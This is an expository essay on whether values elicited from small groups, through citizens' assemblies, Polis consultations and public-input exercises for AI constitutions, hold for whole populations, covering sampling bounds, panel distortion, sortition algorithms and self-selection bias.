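# Do the values elicited from small groups hold for whole populations? Citizens' assemblies, Polis and public input to AI

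## What is being transferred, and four ways to test it

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), and Anthropic trained a language model on those principles. CIP thought this might be one of the first times that members of the public had deliberately steered a large language model as a group.

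That model was a research experiment, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since sought public input on how its products behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how over 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers, after which OpenAI adopted changes to the document that sets its models' default behaviour. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would stand for humanity as a whole and could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. In each case, a small group's input is meant to guide decisions that affect a very large number of people. People who ask whether such input "transfers" can mean several things, and good evidence for one may be useless for another.

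### Terms

Value elicitation is any procedure that asks people what they value, or how a system should behave, and records the answers in usable form. Opinion polls, weekend-long discussions and interviews with a chatbot all count. Before a developer can train a model on the answers, somebody has to turn them into an alignment target, a description of the behaviour the model is trained to show. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define it more technically, as a data structure from which a developer can derive an objective function, the quantity that training increases. They treat eliciting answers, reconciling them and training the model as separate stages. Even when the record of what people said is accurate, the later stages can still distort it.

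Several of today's alignment targets are long public documents. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Anthropic's is a constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document's content directly shapes how Claude behaves. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents.

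The target population is the set of people whose values the alignment target should reflect. A chatbot's users, the people its answers affect, and the citizens of the country that regulates it are different populations, and a perfect sample of one may be a poor sample of another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the Anthropic exercise, names US adults as its target population and warns that the result was unlikely to reflect other populations.

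In the study of democracy, a minipublic is a small group of citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a large minipublic. *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019) is a statement of minimum standards by specialists in the field. It requires that members be chosen by lottery, known as sortition, that they form a representative subset of the population as far as possible, and that they reach their conclusions after receiving information and discussing it openly. Organisers often adjust the lottery so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region, and specialists disagree about how much adjusting is proper.

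Polis is an open-source online tool for consulting many people at once. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis consultations, describes the procedure. The convener, the person or body running the consultation, provides the first set of short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements, subject to the convener's moderation, but cannot reply to one another. The software then sorts participants into two to five groups by how they voted and shows where the groups agree. Each statement also gets a score, called group-informed consensus, which is the estimated share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together across groups. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If nobody in one group agrees, the score is zero, however large the other group is.

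Neither Anthropic's exercise nor OpenAI's was a minipublic by the standards of Farrell and colleagues, because participants voted or ranked answers alone, without discussion. Anyone who applies findings about citizens' assemblies to AI projects, or the reverse, therefore needs to argue that the findings carry over.

### Four questions

The most familiar worry is sampling, or whether the group's views match those of the target population. Mathematical results on group size and studies of who accepts an invitation to take part both bear on this. Large international surveys show how far views differ between the groups that a sample might miss. Some researchers now fill gaps in a sample with language models that answer in place of people who weren't asked, so tests of the models' accuracy are also evidence about sampling.

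The question of repetition is whether a second group, under the same procedure, would reach the same result as the first. It might not, even if the first group closely matched the population on the day it convened, perhaps because of one persuasive member or the order of the agenda. Experiments that set several groups the same task are the most direct evidence. Research on strategic answers also matters, because people who answered frankly in a pilot may answer tactically once they know that a model for millions of people depends on their answers. The procedure also has to stay fixed, which software can make difficult. Gelauff found that nobody can rebuild the opinion groups in a Polis export from the votes alone, because the program carries its grouping forward from one round of calculation to the next.

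Acceptance means that people who took no part endorse the result. Klingefjord and colleagues call this legitimacy and make it a criterion of a good alignment target. They hold that the people a model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it. In a trial of their own method, the moral graph, 89% of participants thought the outcome fair, but because they had all taken part, the figure is weak evidence about anyone else. Better evidence comes from referendums and surveys after citizens' assemblies, and from fresh-sample tests, in which researchers show a result to new people from the target population and measure their agreement.

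The remaining question is whether a model trained on the result acts as the population wants. Huang and colleagues define alignment with public input this way, but acknowledge that they had no direct measure of it. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions for models, noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's production models do not fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind revisions of the text, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI published test scenarios alongside that account, but such tests compare a model with a document, and the document may not reflect what the population wanted.

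In this invented case, the four tests give different results. A developer selects 400 adults by lottery in one country to spend a weekend considering the rule "The assistant should volunteer bad news about a user's health." At first contact, 45% of the participants favour the rule, against 44% in a national survey, so the sampling is good. By Sunday evening 70% favour it. A second group of 400 ends at 68%, so the result repeats. But when the developer shows the rule to a fresh sample, only 47% endorse it, so it fails the test of acceptance. The developer trains a model on the rule anyway, and the model gives survival statistics to people who asked about hospital parking, which nobody in either group wanted.

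If the rule were instead "The assistant should be honest", 96% of a lopsided group of young volunteers might back it, and so might 96% of almost any fresh sample. In that case, a bad sample would have produced an acceptable rule, but the rule would still leave open what the model should do about the diagnosis. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which reanalyzed the PRISM dataset on what people want from chatbots, found something similar in real answers. Truthfulness looked like a universal wish, but people meant different things by it.

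### Current and considered opinion

Whether the jump from 45% to 70% is a fault depends on whether the developer wanted current or considered opinion. Current opinion is what people would tell a pollster today, and considered opinion is what the same people would think after learning about the issue and discussing it. According to *Considered Opinions*, a paper on deliberative polling in Britain, an ordinary poll shows current opinion, however little thought went into it, while a deliberative poll should show considered opinion.

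James Fishkin, now at Stanford, originated deliberative polling in 1988. Organisers put the same questions to a random sample before and after a weekend of balanced briefing papers, small-group discussion and questions to competing experts. The changes can be large. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, support in a British exercise in January 2010 for full disclosure of communications between lobbyists and MPs or civil servants fell from 89% to 59%. In South Korea in August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. A developer basing a rule on the British results could accurately cite either 89% or 59% support from the same people, depending on whether it used their answers from before or after the weekend.

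Stanford University presents the later figures as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed. This is an inference, because the wider public did not take part in the weekend of deliberation.

In the invented case, the group ended at 70%, 26 points above the national survey's 44%. One of those points was there at the start and comes from who took part. The other 25 came with the information and discussion. All 26 points are error if a developer wants current opinion. If the developer wants considered opinion, the 25 points are the purpose of the exercise, and a poll cannot show whether they are right. Checking that would require knowing what the whole population would think after the same weekend, which nobody can observe. Repeating the exercise helps in part. A second group that ends at 68% suggests that the change came from the procedure and not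 from chance features of one group, but slanted briefing papers could still have pushed both groups the same way.

The split also depends on when the organisers first question participants. People who know they are about to attend start reading and talking about the issue in advance. openDemocracy, a politics website, describes a design with three questionnaires that allows for this. Comparing the first interview with the final questionnaire gives the total effect, including preparation, while comparing the questionnaire at the start of the weekend with the final one gives the effect of the weekend alone. Researchers who first question people on arrival will wrongly attribute changes caused by preparation to recruitment.

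None of this settles which opinion a developer should want. The political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that outsiders have no good reason to defer to a minipublic's conclusions, since they did not reach those conclusions themselves. Anyone who accepts her argument will give current opinion more weight. The AI exercises have mostly collected something close to current opinion. Anthropic's participants cast an average of 34 votes each without debating one another, and OpenAI said its own method needed more time for deliberation.

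### People, treatments, outcomes and contexts

Social scientists treat these as problems of external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for people, procedures, measures and settings outside the study. Egami and Hartman (2023) formalise the idea in *Elements of External Validity*. A study estimates an average effect for participants P, treatment T, outcome Y and context c. The researcher wants the average effect for a target P\*, T\*, Y\* and c\*, and each mismatch is a separate way the inference can fail. No study is valid for every target, so researchers have to name theirs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same requirement to trials of AI systems, where researchers are strongly tempted to generalise and the systems change quickly.

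The framework concerns effects, such as how far a discussion moves opinion, while an elicitation exercise mostly measures levels, such as the share of people who favour a rule. The four headings still apply, but levels need more caution. Egami and Hartman note that for some questions convenience samples give about the right effect, because the effect varies little from person to person. That does not make the level right. If AI enthusiasts are more likely to take part and to favour permissive rules, the exercise will overstate support for those rules even when discussion moves everyone equally.

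So for people, the condition must be that taking part is unrelated to the answer once researchers adjust for the traits they measured. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to US adults on age, gender, income and geography. They also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without the screen had produced poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English. Weighting cannot recover the views of people a study excluded unless they think like those who remained.

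The treatment in an elicitation exercise is the procedure, including the opening statements, the briefing, the moderation and the time allowed. Gelauff found that participants in Polis consultations had access to fewer than half of the statements. The convener also decides which new statements to let in. With a different convener, the same thousand people could have produced a different list of rules.

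The outcome that matters is how people judge a model's conduct when they encounter it, but researchers often record a vote on a sentence instead. Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that two people who approve the same sentence necessarily share a value. OpenAI came closer by having participants rank actual answers. Researchers and a reasoning model then had to infer general rules from the rankings, and the company did not check its final proposals with the participants. Egami and Hartman think mismatches in treatment and outcome are much harder to fix after a study than before it, which is a reason to design studies that match the target as closely as possible.

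Contexts include the country, the date and the kind of AI system. Egami and Hartman treat a feature as part of the context, rather than as a trait of the people, if it doesn't vary within the study. In an all-American sample, nationality is part of the context, and reweighting the Americans can't produce an estimate for Kenya without an assumption about why the two countries differ. Nationality varies in OpenAI's sample, so reweighting is possible in principle. The data are thin, though, because about a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest were spread over 18 countries.

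Egami and Hartman also distinguish generalising the size of an effect from generalising its direction, which requires much weaker assumptions. This helps with rules that nearly everyone supports or nearly everyone rejects, but it helps less when a cut-off decides which rules a model gets. The selection procedure used by Huang and colleagues resulted in a minimum consensus score of 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement supported by 85% of each group scores 0.7225 and is excluded, while one supported by 86% of each scores 0.74 and is included.

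## How large a random group has to be

A sample of ordinary size is not precise enough for a cut-off that separates 85% support from 86%, as Anthropic's could. Suppose 100 people, drawn at random, answer a yes-or-no question and 60 say yes. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a sample's share and the population's, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the population's share, so support in the population is probably between 50% and 70%. Quadrupling the sample to 400 halves the standard error.

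The size of the population hardly affects the standard error, which is 4.87 points for 100 people from a town of 10,000 and 4.90 for 100 people from a country of 300 million. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs no bigger a sample than a town does, as long as the developer wants one figure for all users. If the developer wants a separate figure for each group of users, each group needs a full sample. OpenAI's exercise had roughly 37 participants per country outside the United States, which would give a standard error of about 8 points for each country even if they were drawn at random.

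### Many statements at once

Elicitation projects usually ask more than one question, and the more they ask, the more likely it is that some estimates will be far off by chance. If 275 statements each have 60% support and each gets 100 votes, the measured support for around ten of them will be off by more than 10 points. Keeping every estimate within 10 points takes more votes per statement, and two standard results show how many.

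Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share in a random sample of n votes misses the true share by ε or more. That chance is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The union bound adds up such chances: the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. It holds even when the errors are connected, as they are here, because the same people vote on many statements. For 275 statements, a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, n has to satisfy

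275 × 2e^(−0.02n) ≤ 0.05

which gives about 465 votes per statement. At 34 votes per participant, the average in Anthropic's exercise, that would take about 3,800 people.

| Number of statements | Votes on each, all within 10 points | Votes on each, all within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 740 |
| 275 | 465 | 1,860 |
| 2,750 | 580 | 2,320 |

Adding statements only slightly raises the number of votes needed on each, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of statements. Halving the margin of error, however, quadruples the votes needed. All these figures are conservative. A normal approximation gives about 350 votes instead of 465.

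Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, prove a more general version. They call a panel representative of a feature, such as age or support for a policy, if the panel's whole distribution on that feature is close to the population's. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which people's values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random panel of order (1/ε²)(ln ℓ + ln(1/δ)) people is within ε of the population on all ℓ features at once. The features do not have to be named before the draw, so a random panel can also balance, within the margin, traits that quotas cannot because the organisers did not think of them or could not measure them.

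These calculations assume that the people who vote on each statement are a random sample, but on Polis each participant sees only some of the statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in the Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing submitted 197 statements and voted on 10.57 of them on average. If the statements each participant sees are chosen at random, the missing votes make estimates for single statements noisier but don't bias them. They are a bigger problem when an organiser wants a short list of statements that also represents minorities.

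Halpern and colleagues show why with three statements. Half the participants approve only A, and the other half approve both B and C, so each statement has 50% support. A list of two has to include A, or half the participants will approve nothing on it. But if no participant voted on more than one of the three, the votes on A, B and C look identical and the organiser can only guess which two to pick. For some list lengths, a plan that fixes in advance who sees which statements needs a number of voters that grows at least as the eleventh power of the number of statements. If the organiser instead chooses what to show each newcomer based on earlier votes, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but early voters then influence what later voters see.

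### Why the winners look too popular

Most projects keep the statements with the highest scores. Suppose all 275 statements have exactly 60% support and each gets 100 votes. The top one will score about 74% by luck, and would score near 60% in a fresh sample. Qiu (2024) points out in *Representative Social Choice* that a score is no longer an unbiased estimate once an option has been picked for maximising it. In real lists some statements are truly more popular than others, so luck plays a smaller part at the top. The top scores still tend to be too high, and the error is worst when there are few votes and the statements have similar support. Polis's consensus score is especially prone to this error because it multiplies shares from separate groups, and a small group's share is noisy.

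Organisers can avoid the problem by using half of the votes to choose the statements and the other half to measure support for them. They can also avoid it by testing the chosen statements on a new sample of people.

The 465-vote calculation covers every statement on the list, including the winners. Suppose each score is within 10 points of the statement's true support. The winner's true support is then at most 10 points below its score, and the score of the statement with the most true support is at most 10 points too low. Since the winner scored at least as high as that statement, its true support is at most 20 points lower. Qiu proves in general that if all scores are within ε of the truth, the choice is within 2ε of the best available. This guarantee is weak for a list of rules with a sharp cut-off, because statements near the cut-off could easily change places if the organisers drew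 a second sample.

### Panels that choose between options

A citizens' assembly usually ends in a decision, and a panel that slightly misjudges the public's average view may still choose the right option or may choose a bad one. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) measures how much worse the panel's choice can be than the best option for the whole population. It treats people and options as points in a space where distance stands for disagreement. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. Distortion is the expected total distance from the whole population to the panel's choice, divided by the smallest such total for any option, in the worst case over all arrangements of people and options. A distortion of 1 means that the panel does as well as the whole population could.

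Their small example has ten people and three options, with social costs of 101, 39 and 49. One possible panel of two people prefers the first option, which has a social cost 101/39, or about 2.6, times that of the best option. Another pair prefers the second option, which is the best. Over all 45 possible pairs, the three options win with probabilities 17/45, 18/45 and 10/45. The expected social cost is about 64.6, which is about 1.66 times the minimum of 39.

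Caragiannis and colleagues prove that distortion never exceeds 3 for any fair lottery, meaning one that gives every person the same chance of a seat, even for a panel of one. Call the population's best option b and the panel's choice x. The panel members' total distance to x is no greater than their total distance to b, so the distance between b and x is at most twice the panel's average distance to b. Averaged over all the panels a fair lottery could draw, the panel's average distance to b equals the population's. A person's distance to x is at most their distance to b plus the distance from b to x, so the population's average distance to x, averaged the same way, is at most three times its average distance to b.

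A rule that always picks the same panel from the same population does worse than random selection. Its distortion can come close to 5 when the panel is a small part of the population. The proof uses a case with two options, in which the panel members very slightly prefer the one that everyone else strongly dislikes. A fixed rule would need to seat a quarter of the population to match the guarantee for one person drawn by lot.

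A distortion of 3 is still poor, but the example that reaches it needs an option tailored to every possible panel. Caragiannis and colleagues show that when the number of options is limited to m, a uniform draw, in which every panel of a given size is equally likely, lowers distortion to 1 + ε with a panel of order (1/ε²) ln(m/ε), again regardless of population size. They also prove that no selection method can reduce the required panel size by more than a constant factor, at least when the number of options is very large.

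The constants are large too. By the formula in the proof, guaranteeing at most 50% excess cost with ten options takes about 400 people. Guaranteeing at most 10% takes about 12,000 people with ten options and about 17,700 with a thousand. No citizens' assembly is that big. The theorem shows how the required size grows, but it cannot guarantee that an assembly of 100 is nearly optimal.

Distortion in real populations may be lower than in the worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated panels of up to 40 people using records of 32,561 people from a 1994 American survey and 2,498 from a 2018 Austrian one. As the panels grew, average distortion fell quickly towards 1, and it fell faster in the Austrian data. The simulations calculated distances from randomly weighted traits such as sex, education and marital status, and used other people in the data as the options. They included no opinions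 on policy. The results support the mathematics for small panels, but they don't show whether people with similar traits want similar things.

### Unlucky draws

An average over all possible panels can hide bad ones. Caragiannis and colleagues imagine a population choosing between two options, in which the number of people who favour the first equals the number of seats on the panel and everyone else favours the second. A uniform draw could seat exactly that minority, though this is extremely unlikely. With 100 seats and a population of a million, the panel would then choose the first option even though 9,999 times as many people favour the second.

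The chance of that draw is negligible, but small groups are often unrepresentative in milder ways. If 40% of the population favours a rule and 60% opposes it, a random panel of 12 has about a 16% chance of having a majority in favour. For a panel of 100, the chance is less than 2%.

Ebadian and Micha's method, Fair Greedy Capture, reduces this risk by spreading the seats out. To fill k seats from n people, the organiser imagines a circle growing around every person at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k people, the organiser picks one of them at random for the panel and sets the others aside. The circles keep growing among the remaining people, and a final lottery fills any leftover seats. Everyone still has the same chance of selection, but a large cluster of similar people can no longer be left without a seat.

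With at least three seats, no panel that this method can produce makes a choice more than 127 times as bad as the best one. This is a proven upper limit, and the true worst case may be far lower. In the simulations, Fair Greedy Capture had lower average distortion than the uniform draw and produced fewer extreme panels. About 8.3% of the people in the American data shared exactly the same traits, and uniform draws sometimes gave them too few seats.

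Organisers need to know where people stand before selecting them by this method, but they usually know people's ages and addresses rather than their values. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) casts doubt on using demographics as a substitute. In simulated panels of 20 to 80 members, quotas on demographic traits, with or without party, matched the population's concerns about as well as a uniform draw did, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Quotas on the concerns themselves reduced the error at every panel size for which such panels existed. Organisers could ask about concerns on the invitation form, although people who knew the purpose might distort their answers.

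Brustle and colleagues calculate how likely a panel drawn uniformly at random is to choose an option far from the population's best one. Their unit of distance is the average distance between a person and that best option. With 51 people, the panel's choice lies within three units of the best option at least 95% of the time, and with 21 people it lies within four. These bounds hold for any number of options, even infinitely many. But no panel size can guarantee a choice within two units with high probability, because in some populations it is impossible to tell from the sample which of two options is best. A stronger guarantee requires assumptions about the options.

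### One policy for many issues

A language model's behaviour is closer to a body of law than to a single decision, because the model has to respond to an enormous number of different requests. No person could give an opinion on all of them. Qiu therefore samples person-issue pairs, drawing an issue at random, with important issues more likely to be drawn, and then recording a random person's preference on it. This resembles the data that developers use to train chatbots, where each rater compares answers to a few prompts.

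From these pairs, a procedure chooses one policy out of a set of candidates. The candidates might be all the legal codes a parliament could pass, or all the behaviours a particular model could learn. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu measures how well a policy does by the average share of people who agree with it, across issues. The number of pairs that makes every candidate's score in the sample accurate to within ε is of order

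(d/ε²) × (ln d + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and d is the VC dimension of the set of candidates. VC dimension, a standard idea in learning theory, is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

Suppose each candidate is a single limit on risk, and the model answers any request below the limit and refuses any above it. Then no candidate can make the model refuse a mild request and answer a more dangerous one. The set of candidates can produce every pattern of answers and refusals on one request but not on two, so its VC dimension is 1. If developers could set the answer to each of 275 requests separately, the VC dimension would be 275, and they would need several hundred times as much data for the same accuracy.

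The extra data helps prevent overfitting. A flexible policy can fit the accidental quirks of the people and issues in the sample, and so do worse on others. If only two raters judged questions about medication and both disliked warnings, a flexible model could learn to drop warnings from medical answers. A model restricted to one level of caution could fit those two raters only by changing its answers everywhere, so the other votes would limit how far it moved. A short constitution limits flexibility in a similar way.

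Qiu's bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a sample size. For large neural networks, bounds based on VC dimension usually require more data than anyone has, although such networks often generalise well with less. The result is more useful as a warning that a thousand people may be plenty for ten general principles but far too few for a model that can learn a separate rule for every kind of request.

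A larger sample also cannot get around Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule for three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose a chatbot can refuse a request, answer with a warning, or answer plainly. One third of the public ranks these, from best to worst, as refuse, warn, plain. Another third ranks them warn, plain, refuse, and the last third plain, refuse, warn. Two thirds then prefer refusing to warning, two thirds prefer warning to answering plainly, and two thirds prefer answering plainly to refusing, so for every response the chatbot could give, a majority prefers a different one.

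Qiu proves similar results for procedures that work from samples. With three or more outcomes, no procedure can meet all of these conditions for every population:

- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It ranks two outcomes using only people's preferences between those two.
- It settles on a definite ranking of any two outcomes, given enough data, unless the public is evenly split between them.

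A second theorem covers policies in which the answer to one issue constrains the answer to another. Similar conditions still conflict if, on at least one issue, there are three or more outcomes that can be reordered in any way in any candidate policy and the result is always another candidate. Two organisers could therefore each have a perfect sample of the same public and still produce different constitutions because they count the votes differently. Recruiting more people would not remove this difference.

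### The assumptions, and attempts to relax them

The core results from Hoeffding to Qiu all assume that organisers draw participants at random, that participants answer sincerely, that the procedure doesn't change their views, and that the alternatives exist beforehand. Recent work has loosened some of these assumptions much further than others.

Researchers have made the most progress with the fixed list of alternatives. Brustle and colleagues let a panel divide a budget among m projects, which allows infinitely many budgets. They lay a fine grid over the possible budgets, apply the many-features result to the grid points, and cover the budgets in between by using the fact that people's costs change smoothly. The panel needs on the order of (m/ε²) ln(1/ε) members, so its size grows with the number of projects and not with the number of possible budgets. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder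 Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for decisions that give each of m options a probability. There are infinitely many such lotteries, but the VC dimension of the problem is at most m.

Text is harder, because nobody can list every statement people might support. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) have a language model write the statements. They want a list of k statements that leaves no large group out. If a group makes up at least one kth of the population and every one of them would rate some other statement above a given level, at least one member must already be assigned a statement they rate that highly. Their procedure achieves this with high probability by showing the model random subsets of people. The size of these subsets depends on k and the complexity of people's preferences over statements, and does not grow with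 the population. The proof assumes the model can write the ideal statement for any subset and predict perfectly how people will rate it. In the researchers' trial, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale.

In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a chatbot that consults simulated people before it answers a contentious question. They prove that simulating a random sample of the public is enough for approximately proportional representation, and that the sample only needs to grow with the logarithm of the population. The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of preferences and on how faithful the simulations are. Their experiments measured how well the chosen answers represented the simulated people, so they don't show that the answers represented the public.

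Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) add discussion to the theory in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*. They doubt that a large panel would find its members' best option, since people in large groups tend to conform and become less candid. In their model, many random groups of three or four each compare two options, and the option that wins the most of these contests wins overall. Discussion helps because it reveals how strongly people feel. A person who cares a great deal can persuade one who is nearly indifferent, whereas an ordinary ballot counts them equally.

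Without discussion, no deterministic voting rule based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3. Groups of three bring the guarantee down to 2.78 if each group picks the option that is better for its members in total. In a second version of the model, a group's choice is partly random but favours the side with stronger feelings, and groups of four bring the guarantee down to 1.91. Without discussion, even rules that use chance cannot guarantee a distortion below 2.11. Pairs don't reliably help, because their distortion can reach 4.41 in the first version. The guarantees also weaken if persuasion depends less on how much people care. People in these groups can persuade each other, but their underlying preferences stay fixed, so the model leaves out the changes in preference that deliberative polls are meant to produce.

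This work deals less with whether people answer sincerely. Qiu leaves incentives for a later study. Brustle and colleagues allow a panel to make an imperfect decision, perhaps because some members act strategically, and show that the decision's shortfall is not much larger for the population than for the panel. They do not say how large the shortfall would be, which depends on how people behave when their answers count.

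The random draw is still the weakest part of the process, because people invited at random can decline. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) deals with the last stage of this problem, when people who have accepted a seat withdraw. Its methods still start from a pool of volunteers, but they choose either reserves or a larger panel in advance so that the final group is expected to stay as close as possible to its quotas.

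Quotas can correct a pool's visible imbalances, but Brustle and colleagues leave open how they change the required panel size. Quotas can also limit how large the panel can be. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used sortition to choose people from the PRISM dataset whose ratings would train a language model. It set quotas on seven traits, including religion, education and employment, to match American adults. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members, some of whom did not live in the United States.

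## Who takes part, and the error self-selection causes

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline or never answer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, put the typical response rate at 2% to 5%. The rates that Jacquet (2017) collected in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* range from 1% for two American initiatives to 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament. Three well-known assemblies on electoral reform, in British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario, had rates of 7.4%, 6.2% and 5.7%, while deliberative polls get around 20%. Organisers calculate these rates in very different ways, so small differences mean little.

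The formulas for random samples apply to the people invited, and to the volunteers among them only if those who accept think like those who don't.

### Who accepts and who refuses

Earlier studies reviewed by Jacquet found that participants were better educated, older, more often male, more interested in politics and more confident of their political influence than the population as a whole. These gaps were smaller than in traditional political activities. Kübler and Rochat, in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* (2024), add that people with little spare time are less likely to attend.

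To find out why people refuse, Jacquet interviewed 34 Belgians who had declined a place in one of three minipublics. The G1000 was a national one-day event on social security, immigration and the distribution of wealth. The G100 was a weekend meeting in a small municipality, and the Climate Citizens Parliament was a provincial panel that met over three weekends. Each had an acceptance rate of about 3%. The province got 75 volunteers from 2,500 letters. The G100's organisers recruited three participants by calling 115 random phone numbers and the other 44 through friends, family and advertising.

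People often refused because they wanted to keep their free time for family or work, had something else on that day, or thought the event would change nothing. Less often, they felt that they knew too little, disliked speaking in a group, or rejected politics altogether and saw the invitation as manipulation by politicians. One woman who often signed petitions online declined because she could not bear strangers looking at her, so an online consultation might have reached her.

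Some of these reasons for refusing are more likely than others to bias the result. A wedding on the same weekend probably has nothing to do with a person's views on immigration, so refusals of that kind leave the organisers with fewer volunteers but do little to bias the result. Distrust of politicians probably does go with different views on policy. Jacquet chose the interviewees for variety, so the interviews can't be used to estimate what share of refusals bias the result.

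### How a two-stage lottery works

Organisers try to correct the imbalance with a second lottery. They first invite thousands of people at random. Those willing to take part fill in a short form about themselves and enter a pool. The organisers then set quotas, a minimum and maximum number of seats for each trait, roughly in proportion to the population. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women. Finally, a computer program draws people from the pool so that the panel meets every quota.

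The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited this way in autumn 2026 for an assembly on public safety and surveillance technology. It sent its *Cambridge Civic Assembly Questionnaire* to randomly selected households, and only one member of each household could apply for one of 40 places. A person living alone therefore had a better chance of taking part than someone with four housemates who also wanted to go.

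Suppose a third of a city's adults are graduates, and the organisers invite 10,000 adults to fill a panel of 30. If 6% of graduates and 1.5% of everyone else accept, the pool has 200 graduates and 100 non-graduates. A simple random draw from the pool would seat about 20 graduates. Quotas of 10 graduates and 20 non-graduates restore the city's proportions by giving each graduate in the pool a 5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 20% chance. The average invited adult's chance of a seat is then 0.3% in both groups, since 6% of 5% equals 1.5% of 20%.

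Drawing people at random to fill quotas is easy when the quotas cover a single trait, but the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had between four and eight sets of quotas each. Many organisers used an older program that filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. In nine of the ten assemblies, this program gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat, typically those with several over-represented traits.

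Flanigan and colleagues' program, LEXIMIN, instead computes a lottery over whole panels that meet all the quotas. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In one assembly with 825 volunteers and 75 seats, the average chance was 9.1%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, whereas LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.4%. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) presents a later method that lets organisers set each volunteer's chance and then makes the choice of panel as random as possible. Both methods share out seats fairly among volunteers, but neither can correct for the absence of the 95% or more of invited people who never volunteered.

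### What quotas leave out

Age and region predict interest in politics, trust and free time only loosely. In the example, suppose 30% of non-graduates distrust the government. If only 0.5% of this distrustful group accept the invitation, compared with about 1.9% of other non-graduates, the overall rate is still 1.5%. Distrustful people then make up 10% of the non-graduates in the pool, so on average they get two of the 20 non-graduate seats instead of the six they would have in a true cross-section.

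The panel would still match the city exactly on education. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* found that demographic quotas can miss people's attitudes, in this case their concern about climate. A quota on trust would help bring the share of distrustful people on the panel closer to their share of the city, but those who filled it would still be unusual among distrustful people because they answer official letters.

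Quotas on single traits do not control combinations of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people without having the right number of young women. If a panel of 40 has 20 women and 10 young people, all 10 young people could be men.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in a sample's average:

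sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of answers across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, also across the whole population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split, and ρ is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to take part.

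The formula comes from rearranging the definition of an average. Let R be 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be a person's answer. The sample average is the population average of R × Y, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. The formula holds however people came to take part, but it assumes that they answer truthfully.

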